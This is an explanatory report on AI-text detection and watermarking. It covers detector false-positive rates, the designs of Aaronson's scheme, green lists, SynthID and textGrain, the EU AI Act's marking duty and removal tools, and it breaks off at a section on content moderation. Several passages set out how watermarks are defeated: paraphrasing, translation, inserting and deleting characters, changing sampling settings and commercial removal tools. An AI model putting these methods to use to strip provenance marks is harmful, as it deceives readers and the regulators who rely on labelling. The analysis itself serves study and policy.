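Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. This differs markedly from the 2023 result, but applicants to a competitive graduate program probably write more fluent English than many school pupils still learning the language.

Software can recognize AI text that nobody has altered, so it was wrong to conclude in 2023 that it could not. OpenAI's doubt about detection in the long term applies more to text that someone has edited or disguised.

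### Polished and disguised text

Many writers draft a text themselves and ask a model to improve it. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested how detectors classify such text, using 642 academic abstracts. The detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini 3 Flash polished those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%.

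Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a risk to honest writers. But their prompt asked the model to rewrite the prose, not just correct the grammar, so the detectors were right that AI had supplied some of the wording. Whether such a flag is an error depends on what the school allows. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on edited texts because of a similar disagreement over what counts as AI prose. Their benchmarks apply that label to a human text after even a light edit (in one set, the median text had 2% of its words changed), while Pangram applies it only above a certain amount of editing.

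A detector's success against one humanizer is a poor guide to how it will do against another, and test results conflict. Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized passages in the Chicago study, but when Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Pangram and GPTZero caught no more than 4% of the AI rewrites. In a public comparison from October 2026, which Wang and colleagues analyzed, seven commercial detectors scored the output of 11 humanizers. The average probability of human authorship they assigned ranged from 0.13 to 0.96, depending on the humanizer. The lowest average went to the humanizer from the same company as the one that had evaded both detectors in the study by Karr and colleagues. The detectors may have become better at catching it, or differences in the texts and settings may explain the result.

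Humanizers also damage the text. Wang and colleagues found that each tool changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases. A careful cheat can correct these errors, and students have a reason to do so. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* (2025), Jabarian said that students and many others were already changing how they write to get past detectors.

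### What a small error rate means in a school

Schools adopted detectors quickly. When OpenAI withdrew its classifier, Times Higher Education reported that universities had run 65 million essays through the AI detector from the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin in three months. If people had written 90% of those essays, a false positive rate of 1% would produce 585,000 false alarms, and 0.01% would still produce 5,850.

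Suppose a university checks 100,000 essays a year, and 10,000 of them are AI-written. The detector catches 9,700 of the AI-written essays (97%) if students submit them unaltered, but only 400 (4%) if those students all use an effective humanizer.

| False positive rate | Honest essays flagged per year | Share of alarms that are right, unaltered AI essays | Share of alarms that are right, humanized AI essays |
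|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 92% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 99% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 99.9% | 98% |

At the lowest rate, nearly every essay the detector flags would be AI-written. But it would catch only 400 of the 10,000 AI-written essays, and it would still wrongly flag nine honest ones a year. Those students would find it hard to clear themselves. A plagiarism check points to a source that a teacher can compare with the essay, whereas an AI detector may offer little more than a score.

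The risk also builds up over a degree. If errors are independent, a student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm with a false alarm rate of 1% per essay, and a 4% chance with a rate of 0.1%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose natural style resembles AI writing may set off the detector repeatedly. A teacher could easily take the repeated alarms as confirmation that the student used AI.

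Even a perfect detector of AI wording would not show who came up with the ideas. Desai and colleagues included stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas, and Pangram labeled 96% of them human, which is correct about the wording. A teacher who wants to know whose argument an essay contains needs other evidence. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and disclosed AI use, and asking the student to explain the work.

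## How does a text watermark work, and what limits it?

A company that watermarks its model's text adds a statistical signal while the model is writing. Anyone with the key can then test for that signal and calculate in advance how often the test will wrongly flag human text. Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero instead look for habits of style in finished text, so someone has to test them on a great deal of human writing to learn their false positive rate.

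The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) sorts the options for text into five groups: watermarks, structural marking, metadata, logging and detection software. Metadata is a poor fit because copying text out of a file leaves the metadata behind. With logging, a company stores everything its model writes and searches the record later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considered this while on leave at OpenAI, said in a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, that a searchable record could reveal how other people had used the model. It would also match text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

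### From probabilities to a keyed choice

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits l into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ) ÷ Σ exp(lᵢ).

The server draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

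Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The model is very unlikely to continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both plausible, and readers will rarely care which. Normally a random number determines the choice. A long answer contains many such choices, and a watermark uses them to carry a pattern.

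To embed the watermark, the server replaces the random number used to choose each token with a pseudorandom one, which looks random but which anyone with the secret key can recompute. The server runs the key and the last few tokens through a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking number, and uses that number as the seed for choosing the next token. The detector needs only the text and the key to recompute the seed at every position and measure whether the tokens match the choices the seeds favor more often than chance would explain.

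### Aaronson's scheme

In the scheme Aaronson described in his lecture, the seed determines a number u between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. The server picks the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. If the candidates are equally probable, this is the token with the largest u.

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.7 and gets the random number 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.3 and gets 0.8. The values are 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37 for "grey" and 0.8^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.48 for "overcast", so the server writes "overcast". Other seeds give different numbers, and over all possible seeds "grey" wins exactly 70% of the time, so the watermark changes the source of the randomness without changing the model's odds.

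The detector looks up the number u for each token in the text. *MirrorMark* (2026) explains that these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text and skew toward 1 in marked text. The size of the skew depends on how much choice the model had. If the chosen token had probability p, its u averages 1 ÷ (1 + p), which is 0.91 for a probability of 0.1 and 0.67 for 0.5. A token that was certain to appear averages 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, so it adds no evidence of a watermark.

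An OpenAI engineer, Hendrik Kirchner, built a working prototype. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. With a fixed key, the scheme produces the same answer to the same prompt every time, so a user who asks again for a different version may not get one.

### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that changes token probabilities instead. At each step, a seed computed from the previous token randomly splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, the server never picks a red token. A person who doesn't know the lists would choose red about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 green tokens in a row is 1 in 65,536.

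But a strict ban on red tokens damages the text. After "Barack" the next word is almost always "Obama", and the ban blocks it whenever the split makes "Obama" red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore proposed a softer rule that adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token. If a green word and a red word each have a 50% chance, setting δ = 2 raises the green word's chance to 88%. A red word with a 99.9% chance drops only to 99.3%, so "Obama" is still chosen almost every time.

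Unlike Aaronson's scheme, this one changes the model's probabilities even when averaged over all keys. If "grey" has a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30%, and each is equally likely to be green or red, δ = 2 lowers the average probability of "grey" to about 65%.

To test a passage, the detector counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number that are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. The result measures how many standard deviations the count lies above what unmarked text would give.

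If half the vocabulary is green and each word counts as one token, a 200-word passage written by a human would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A passage with 130 green words would have z = (130 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their cut-off at z = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000. A university that checked 90,000 human-written essays a year would expect about three false alarms.

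If someone replaces half of the passage with unmarked text, the 100 remaining marked words include about 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50, so the green count falls to 115 and z to about 2.1. Human-written passages score that high about 1.7% of the time. If the university lowered its cut-off to catch this passage, it would wrongly flag about 1,500 honest essays, so the score is far too weak to support an accusation.

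A mark can be stronger than the one in this example. In experiments by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 200-token passages from a small open model averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z of about 8.4. The detector caught 98.4% of the passages at the cut-off of 4. Most of the misses were near-copies of human text that the model had memorized, where the watermark could do little to increase the share of green tokens.

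The calculated false alarm rate also assumes that each token's color is independent of the others. A person who repeatedly writes "Barack Obama" breaks that assumption, because the pair gets the same color every time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once.

### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. A small version with three rounds works like this:

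1. The server draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities. A likely word may appear several times.
2. The seed gives every word in the vocabulary three scores, one per round, each of them 0 or 1.
3. The server pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the word with the higher first-round score goes through, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The four survivors meet in new pairs under their second-round scores, and the last two under their third-round scores. The winner becomes the next token.

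Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, and in a single round "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0. "Overcast" wins only if both candidates are "overcast", which happens a quarter of the time, so the chance of "grey" rises from 50% to 75%. Another seed would reverse the scores. Averaged over all seeds, each word keeps its original probability, as in Aaronson's scheme, as long as every match has exactly two competitors. Matches with more competitors give a stronger mark but distort these probabilities.

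The detector averages the scores of the text's words across all rounds. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text scores higher. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates, but software can compute its effect on the probabilities directly. Each round leaves less randomness in the model's choice of word, so later rounds add less. According to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), weakening each round can improve detection overall because it leaves more randomness for later rounds.

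Google tested whether users would notice its watermark by sending a random share of Gemini chatbot queries to a watermarked model and comparing about 20 million responses with and without the mark. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favored the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that another Google model, the smaller Gemma 7B, gave to 3,000 questions. They found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark increased the time Gemma 7B took to produce each token by 0.57%.

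This is good evidence that individual answers don't get worse, but weaker evidence that they stay varied, since a user who rates one answer can't see whether other people received something similar. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that their configuration somewhat reduces the differences between responses, though by less than Aaronson's method does at the same detection performance.

They also compared detection on answers from three small open models, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. SynthID-Text caught more watermarked passages than Aaronson's method at the same length, though its advantage shrank as the models' word choices became less predictable. The version of SynthID-Text with more competitors per match caught substantially more than green lists did for the same effect on text quality.

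### Short passages and fixed wording

All three designs accumulate evidence slowly, a little from each word. In the green-list test, z grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of a model's words are green, a detector needs about 180 words to reach z = 4. If only 55% are green, it needs 1,600.

OpenAI's newer textGrain watermark is also harder to detect in short text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's results for passages about psychology, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the mark in about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words) and about 80% of 200-token passages. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics.

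Mathematical text is difficult to watermark because its wording is often fixed. Entropy measures how much freedom a model has in choosing each token. It is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is, as after "2 + 2 =". Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, notes that code and factual passages carry less of the watermark for the same reason. If a person asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the few corrections may carry too little of the watermark to detect.

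Watermarks may be harder to detect in text from better models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can make them even more certain. A developer therefore can't assume that detection rates measured on one model will hold for its successor.

### Edited and rewritten text

Aaronson expected his watermark to survive a few inserted or deleted words, but said it would not survive paraphrasing by another AI. In OpenAI's tests of textGrain, smaller changes also weakened detection. Fan Xiaoli (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that the detection rate for 400-token passages fell from 92% to 66% when the testers replaced 10% of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

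Changing one word can also remove the watermark evidence from the words after it, because their seeds depend on it. Dathathri and colleagues computed each seed from the four preceding tokens, so a token keeps its evidence only if it and the four before it are intact. When random edits change a tenth of the tokens, about 59% of positions keep their evidence, and when they change a quarter, about 24% do. A shorter window would survive edits better, but the same seeds would recur more often within a text, which can introduce repetition and lower its quality.

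Some of textGrain's fragility comes from its designers' decision to limit how much the key can influence word choice, which keeps answers varied. In a simplified example from Fan's interview with Xiang Li, first author of OpenAI's technical report, the words "warm" and "cold" are equally likely. Half of the keys give "warm" a 70% chance and half give it 30%. Either word can still appear once the key is fixed, whereas in Aaronson's scheme the key fully determines the choice.

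Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved that after heavy editing this design can be harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme. They considered very long texts of n tokens in which a fraction n^(−p) of positions keep the mark, and the model's chance of choosing something other than its top token is n^(−q). In the basic version of textGrain, detection is possible when p + q < 1/2. For Aaronson's scheme the condition is 2p + q < 1, which is easier to meet whenever q is above zero.

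For a text of 10,000 tokens in which the top token usually has a 90% chance, q is 0.25. The limits are then about 10% of positions surviving for textGrain and about 3% for Aaronson's scheme. The theorem ignores constant factors, so these figures are only rough estimates. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee constructed a toy scheme that preserves the same amount of randomness and stays detectable where textGrain does not, so a better design may lose less detectability.

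### Keys, forgeries and unmarked models

Each company has its own key, and possibly its own method. Anthropic's detector can estimate whether Claude helped write a text, but it can't recognize another company's model or confirm that a person wrote the text. A teacher who wanted to rule out AI would have to check with every provider, and still couldn't rule out models that leave no mark.

A public detector would help teachers, but it would also let people check whether their edits had hidden the watermark. Aaronson warned that public access might make a watermark easier to understand and remove. OpenAI initially restricted its text detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, citing missed watermarks and false positives.

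Watermarks can also be forged. Dathathri and colleagues list this attack, called spoofing, among the unsolved weaknesses of these systems. The calculated false positive rate covers only chance matches, so it does not protect a student whom someone sets out to frame. Even a genuine mark does not show what the author contributed. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a watermark because Claude chose every word.

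The largest gap in coverage comes from models that don't mark their output. All of these schemes work when the model draws each token, and whoever runs the model controls that step. Aaronson said his scheme depended on OpenAI controlling its own servers. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the watermarking code. Some users of hosted models have the same choice, since OpenAI left textGrain off by default for businesses whose software uses its models through the API.

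A watermark detector can identify at most the share of AI text that carries a watermark. If models that watermark their output wrote 60% of the AI-generated essays at a school and a detector caught 95% of those, it would find 57% of all the AI-generated essays, even if no student had changed a word.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves standing

Engineers can strengthen a watermark against particular edits, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that this has a limit. Under two assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can erase any watermark without significantly lowering the quality of the output, even without knowing the key or the method.

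- **Judging quality.** The attacker can tell whether a text is as good a response to the prompt as the original was.
- **Varying the text.** The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead to almost any other good response.

The proof relies on the false positive rate. If a detector rarely flags unmarked text, marked texts must be a small minority of the good responses to a prompt, so an attacker who can move freely among good responses will almost certainly arrive at one without a mark. The new text doesn't have to keep the original meaning. Someone cheating on an essay, for example, only needs another essay that would earn the same grade.

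Both assumptions can fail. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker can't vary it, but the model couldn't have marked it either. An attacker may also be a poor judge of specialized work. Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumptions will become easier to meet as models improve, partly because checking a text is usually easier than writing one. Some cryptographers have proved that marks can't be removed, but only by assuming that the attacker has limited knowledge of high-quality text. An attacker without such limits could train a separate model and ignore the marked one.

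Zhang and colleagues also tested their argument on three text watermarks, using a model with 7 billion parameters. For green lists, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4, as judge, rated the original texts only slightly better, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. That average covers only the texts from which they had removed the mark, so it may understate the typical loss of quality.

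The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which resist only specified kinds of change. At a minimum, they identify text copied and pasted without changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI-generated text out of training data and to make cheating or misinformation more expensive or inconvenient.

The best ordinary detectors already catch most of that undisguised text without a key or any cooperation from the model's maker. But a watermark's operator can calculate its rate of accidental false alarms, and a watermark doesn't depend on AI prose sounding different from human prose. SynthID-Text also performed consistently across languages, while detectors do poorly in languages missing from their training data. A developer could reasonably expect a watermark to expose some careless use of its own model, but should expect little from it against people who are willing to rewrite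 the text or can switch to an unmarked model.

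## When were the promised labels and watermarks switched on?

In July 2023, seven US companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to develop watermarks or provenance systems for audio and visual content, along with tools to check whether their own systems had made a given item. This commitment left out text, although it is often remembered as a promise to watermark AI content in general. A company could therefore leave every chatbot answer unmarked and still keep its word.

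The commitment also had no deadline. It applied only to systems introduced after a company had developed its marking method, so a company could spend years developing the method without formally being late.

In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. It too covered audio, video and images, such as a faked recording of a candidate or a video giving voters the wrong polling date. The signatories included social platforms such as TikTok and X as well as companies that make generators. The platforms' participation mattered because a label helps viewers only if the platform keeps and displays it.

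### Signed labels for images, audio and video

The main label promised for these media was C2PA metadata. When a generator makes an image, it writes a record of which tool made the file and when. It also computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the image data and signs the record and the hash with a private key. Anyone with C2PA software can check that the signature belongs to a known issuer and that the hash still matches the image. The check fails if the image or the record has been changed, and a forger can't produce a valid OpenAI signature without OpenAI's key.

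Deleting a C2PA record is much easier than forging one. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the ordinary events that can remove or break the metadata. The remaining file gives no sign that it ever had a label. Camera makers and news organizations use the same standard for genuine pictures, but most genuine pictures have no C2PA record either, so a missing record is almost no help in telling whether a picture is genuine.

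OpenAI began attaching C2PA records to images from its DALL·E 3 generator in early 2024, within months of the White House commitments. It did not add SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to its images until May 2026. The watermark is in the pixels and can survive a screenshot, though it holds less information than a C2PA record. OpenAI previewed a public tool for checking images at the same time, and on July 31 it extended both the watermark and the tool to audio.

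The public checker for images therefore came two years and ten months after the White House commitments, and the one for audio came after three years. OpenAI had taken smaller steps earlier, including an audio watermark in its Voice Engine tool and a 2024 research preview of an image classifier. The checker recognizes only OpenAI's marks. OpenAI warns that a file may have come from its tools even if the checker finds no marks, for example because compression or cropping can prevent detection.

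mvidmar, a newsletter writer, reported around June 2026 that Google had applied its SynthID watermark to more than 10 billion items, including images, audio, video and text.

Many other companies did much less. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2026) examined AI image generators before the EU's legal duty applied, and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them and adequate labeling of deepfakes in 18%. The share of images that are watermarked could be well above 38% if the most popular generators are more likely to mark their output. That would still be little help against deliberate misuse, because a forger can choose a generator without adequate watermarking.

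Two press audits in 2025 tested whether platforms labeled AI-generated material after it was uploaded. The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials intact, on eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Indicator, a publication about online deception, tested 516 posts of AI-generated material and found that platforms had correctly labeled only about 30% of them.

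If 38% of fake images came from generators that marked them, and platforms labeled 30% of those, viewers would see a label on about 11% of the fakes. This is only an illustration, because the audits used different material, but two partly working steps can leave most fakes unlabeled even when nobody is trying to evade the system.

Some platforms in China do check uploads. The country's labeling rules require generators to put hidden labels in file metadata and platforms to provide labeling functions. *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险* (Yin Jielin, 2026) describes a test in which reporters from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily posted AI images of handmade jewelry on several platforms without declaring them. Every platform labeled the images within ten minutes. The reporters then ran the same images through removal tools, most of which sell for 1 to 10 yuan (less than $2), and when they posted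 the images again, the labels no longer appeared. Some users asked where they could buy the earrings, which did not exist.

Experts Yin interviewed said the tools rewrote the metadata and added noise to the pixels. One said this would not erase a true hidden watermark. Platforms missed the altered images because their first check mostly looks for keywords in the metadata. Examining the pixels of every upload would take a lot of computing and slow down posting.

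### The text watermark OpenAI held back

No company had promised to mark text, but OpenAI had been able to do it for years. Hendrik Kirchner's prototype was working by November 2022, the month ChatGPT launched. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that OpenAI's watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to interpret without a false positive rate and a passage length, and it can't be compared directly with the detection rates OpenAI published in 2026.

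*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) also quotes the Journal's description of two surveys from April 2023. In the first, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users believed that cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not.

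People often don't do what they say they will in surveys, so OpenAI would probably not have lost 30% of its use. But even a much smaller loss would have been a strong reason to wait, since the benefits would have gone mostly to teachers and readers. Willison concluded more harshly that, with several good models on the market, a determined cheat could pick one without a watermark, so the company that added a watermark would lose customers and stop little cheating.

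OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In August 2024 it wrote that its method was highly accurate and withstood local changes, but that people could defeat it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting those characters. Deleting the characters changes the seeds that the detector computes, so it no longer finds the pattern.

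The company also worried that a watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. A watermark could correctly show that a student had used ChatGPT to improve an essay, and a teacher could still wrongly treat that as cheating. This differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found in 2023, in which detectors mistook human essays for AI text.

Google, by contrast, announced in May 2024 that SynthID would mark text in its Gemini chatbot, and later that year it released the method as open source. According to mvidmar, Google was still the only company with a text watermark in production two years later. In a live test on Gemini, Google had found no measurable loss of user satisfaction, but those users did not know which answers were marked, so the test did not address OpenAI's worry about users who did know.

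### Article 50 and the Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act made marking a legal duty. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, as well as audio, images and video, in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but a later amendment gave systems on the EU market before that date until December 2 to comply, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

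The Act's standard for marking is flexible. Marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026), and the Act also allows for the cost of implementation and the state of the art. A provider can therefore argue that no known watermark survives a thorough rewrite. The argument that a watermark might drive customers to a competitor would be much weaker, because a competitor serving the EU has the same duty.

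On June 10, 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that turned the standard into specific measures. Independent academic experts wrote it with more than 100 participants from industry, academia and civil society. According to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Code asks providers for several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata and invisible watermarks. Companies can comply in other ways, but for signatories the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Anthropic put the number of signatories at around 190, including several major model developers.

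OpenAI supported the Code but warned against expecting too much from it. The day after the Code came out, OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) called provenance a nascent field and asked that the Code stay grounded in methods that work in practice. On July 31, two days before the duty applied, its *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) still described marks for text as something to add "as standards and tooling continue to mature".

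The Act's duties don't fully match what readers may want to know. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that the law exempts text a model has only proofread, but also lets a publisher run a fully AI-written article without a visible label. The duty to tell readers about AI text, which is separate from the duty to mark it, covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply when a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

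### Claude worldwide, ChatGPT in Europe

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were adding text watermarks to comply with the AI Act, but they differed on where to apply them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | August 2026 | October 5, 2026 |
| Chatbot text | Marked worldwide on supported models | Marked for eligible users in the EU, over the following weeks |
| Text through the API | Marked by default | Marked only if the customer turns it on |
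| Who may use the text detector | Eligible organizations and selected businesses, in a private preview | Approved researchers and expert organizations, case by case |
| Public checker for other output | Files with Claude's C2PA records | Images and audio |

Anthropic's watermark extended beyond Europe partly because the company, by its own account, had no durable way to limit it by region. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating other approaches, so it has not promised to keep marking text outside Europe. OpenAI did find a way to separate regions, and Rijo reports that it chose a limited launch to learn from real use. A teacher in the United States could therefore receive a watermarked essay from Claude and an unmarked one from ChatGPT, even if neither student had tried to hide anything.

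Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 supported models, including older ones that the company had until December 2 to make compliant. The watermark also applies when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings, which control how the model picks each word from its list of candidates. A developer might therefore be able to get unmarked text from those models by changing a single setting.

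Organizations that can apply to use Anthropic's text detector include regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and European civil society groups. Selected businesses can use it to check their own Claude output. A university may therefore get access while a student accused of using Claude cannot. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds one of the company's watermarks, and does not reveal the user or the prompt.

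On December 2, the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were still struggling to let people check whether the companies' tools had written a text. Scott Aaronson, who had designed OpenAI's early watermarking scheme, told Byrne that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

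### Tools for removing the marks

Tools that claimed to remove Claude's watermark appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of the best-known one in about five hours. *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on August 13 and more than 14,000 six days later. US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, and some subscribers cancelled Claude over the watermark.

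None of this shows that the tools worked. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) noted that nobody could verify the claims because Anthropic had not released its detector. Many of the tools stripped metadata and hidden characters, which would leave Claude's text watermark intact because it uses neither.

The first removal tools may have appeared before there was any watermark to remove. Stanciuc dates the start of Claude's marking to August 2, but on August 14 Anthropic still said that future models would have the watermark. If the tools did come first, their early popularity is evidence that people wanted to evade the watermark, but it can't be used to judge whether they succeeded.

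A tool that rewrites enough of the text could well remove the watermark. Meyer acknowledged early on that the rewriting part of his program did not work yet. By August 19 it did rewrite text, though with no guarantee that the mark would be gone. In OpenAI's own tests, replacing words with synonyms greatly weakened its watermark. Anthropic uses a different method, so those results do not carry over to Claude, but the company says a complete rewrite will remove its mark.

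Keeping the detectors private makes it harder for people to refine these tools. It also helps sellers of tools that do nothing, since their customers can't find out. As more organizations get access to the detectors, it will become easier to tell which tools work.

Konrad Kollnig, one of the researchers behind the audit of image generators, said that neither the EU's AI Act nor Anthropic's terms of service forbid anyone to develop or share tools for removing marks from AI output, according to a summary of foreign press coverage by Taiwan's Sun Media (2026). A user who passed off Claude's text as human work might still break Anthropic's usage policy. The Commission put the burden on providers, whose marks must withstand common changes and malicious acts, including removal. China forbids both removing labels and supplying the means to do it, but Yin's reporters still found dozens of products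 for removing them openly for sale on second-hand trading sites.

### Which delays were technical?

Text watermarks took much longer to deploy than to build. OpenAI had a prototype in 2022 but didn't launch a text watermark until October 2026, while Google was marking Gemini's text in 2024. OpenAI had objected that rewriting and translation could weaken a watermark. This was still true when it launched its own, and results published with the launch showed how easily edits could weaken it. OpenAI therefore released the watermark without first making it robust.

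OpenAI may have spent part of the delay improving the watermark. Its new method, textGrain, keeps more variety in the model's answers than Aaronson's scheme did. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including Google's, but Rijo found no figures for those comparisons in the company's documents. A better design does not explain why the watermark arrived nine weeks after a legal duty took effect, or why OpenAI made it the default for ChatGPT only in the region where the duty applies.

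The 2023 survey suggests a commercial explanation. Some users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not, and Article 50 largely removed that difference among companies serving the EU. The cancellations at Anthropic show that some customers cared, although nobody has published how many left. OpenAI kept the mark optional for API customers, who could decide how it fitted their own legal obligations.

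Images had more of a technical problem, because metadata disappears during ordinary sharing. But Google had introduced a partial remedy, SynthID for images, in August 2023, almost three years before OpenAI adopted it. OpenAI needed a partnership with Google, a direct competitor, to use it, and how soon Google would have agreed is not public. Platforms could examine more uploads more closely, but the obstacle was often the cost of computing, and they would also have to accept slower posting.

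OpenAI took almost four years from late 2022 to start watermarking ChatGPT's text, and did so in response to a law that did not exist when Kirchner built the prototype. Based on the engineering, a forecast of a year or two would have been reasonable. A developer that had counted on the watermark to limit cheating or spam would have had no protection from it in the meantime, and would still have none by default outside the EU.

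Detection for ordinary readers still needs the most technical work. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies running the same open model, each with its own key. Someone checking one social media post would have to consult 100 detectors. A common checking service would need providers to agree on how to share results without exposing their keys.

A May 2026 study for the European Commission called the existing techniques for marking text promising. Its five criteria included whether people can easily check a mark and whether detection works across providers. The Code gives signatories until February 2, 2027, to make their watermark detectors work together, according to the compliance website compliancehub.wiki.

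## Did AI solve content moderation?

At a hearing before two US Senate committees in April 2018, Senator John Thune asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, how the company distinguished hate speech from legitimate political argument. According to the transcript published by the U.S. Congress, Zuckerberg replied that hate speech was one of the hardest problems for AI because it depends on linguistic nuance in many languages. He was optimistic that "over a 5- to 10-year period", or by April 2028 at the latest, Facebook would have tools that could handle some of that nuance and flag posts more accurately.

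Zuckerberg had forecast that software would get better at flagging content, not that it could moderate alone. He also said Facebook would have more than 20,000 people working on security and content review by the end of 2018. The Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg* (2018) made the forecast sound more ambitious, reporting that the tools would flag and remove hate speech before it was posted.

He said AI was already a success against terrorist propaganda. Of the ISIS and al-Qaida content that Facebook took down, its AI systems flagged 99% before any human saw it. Scientific American's *Can AI Really Solve Facebook's Problems?* (2018) reported that the systems found and deleted 99% of the groups' propaganda, which is a much stronger claim. As Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute told The Washington Times (2018), the figure covers only content that Facebook eventually removed. A company that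 removed 100 terrorist posts and missed 900 could still report 99%.

### Three measures of hate speech

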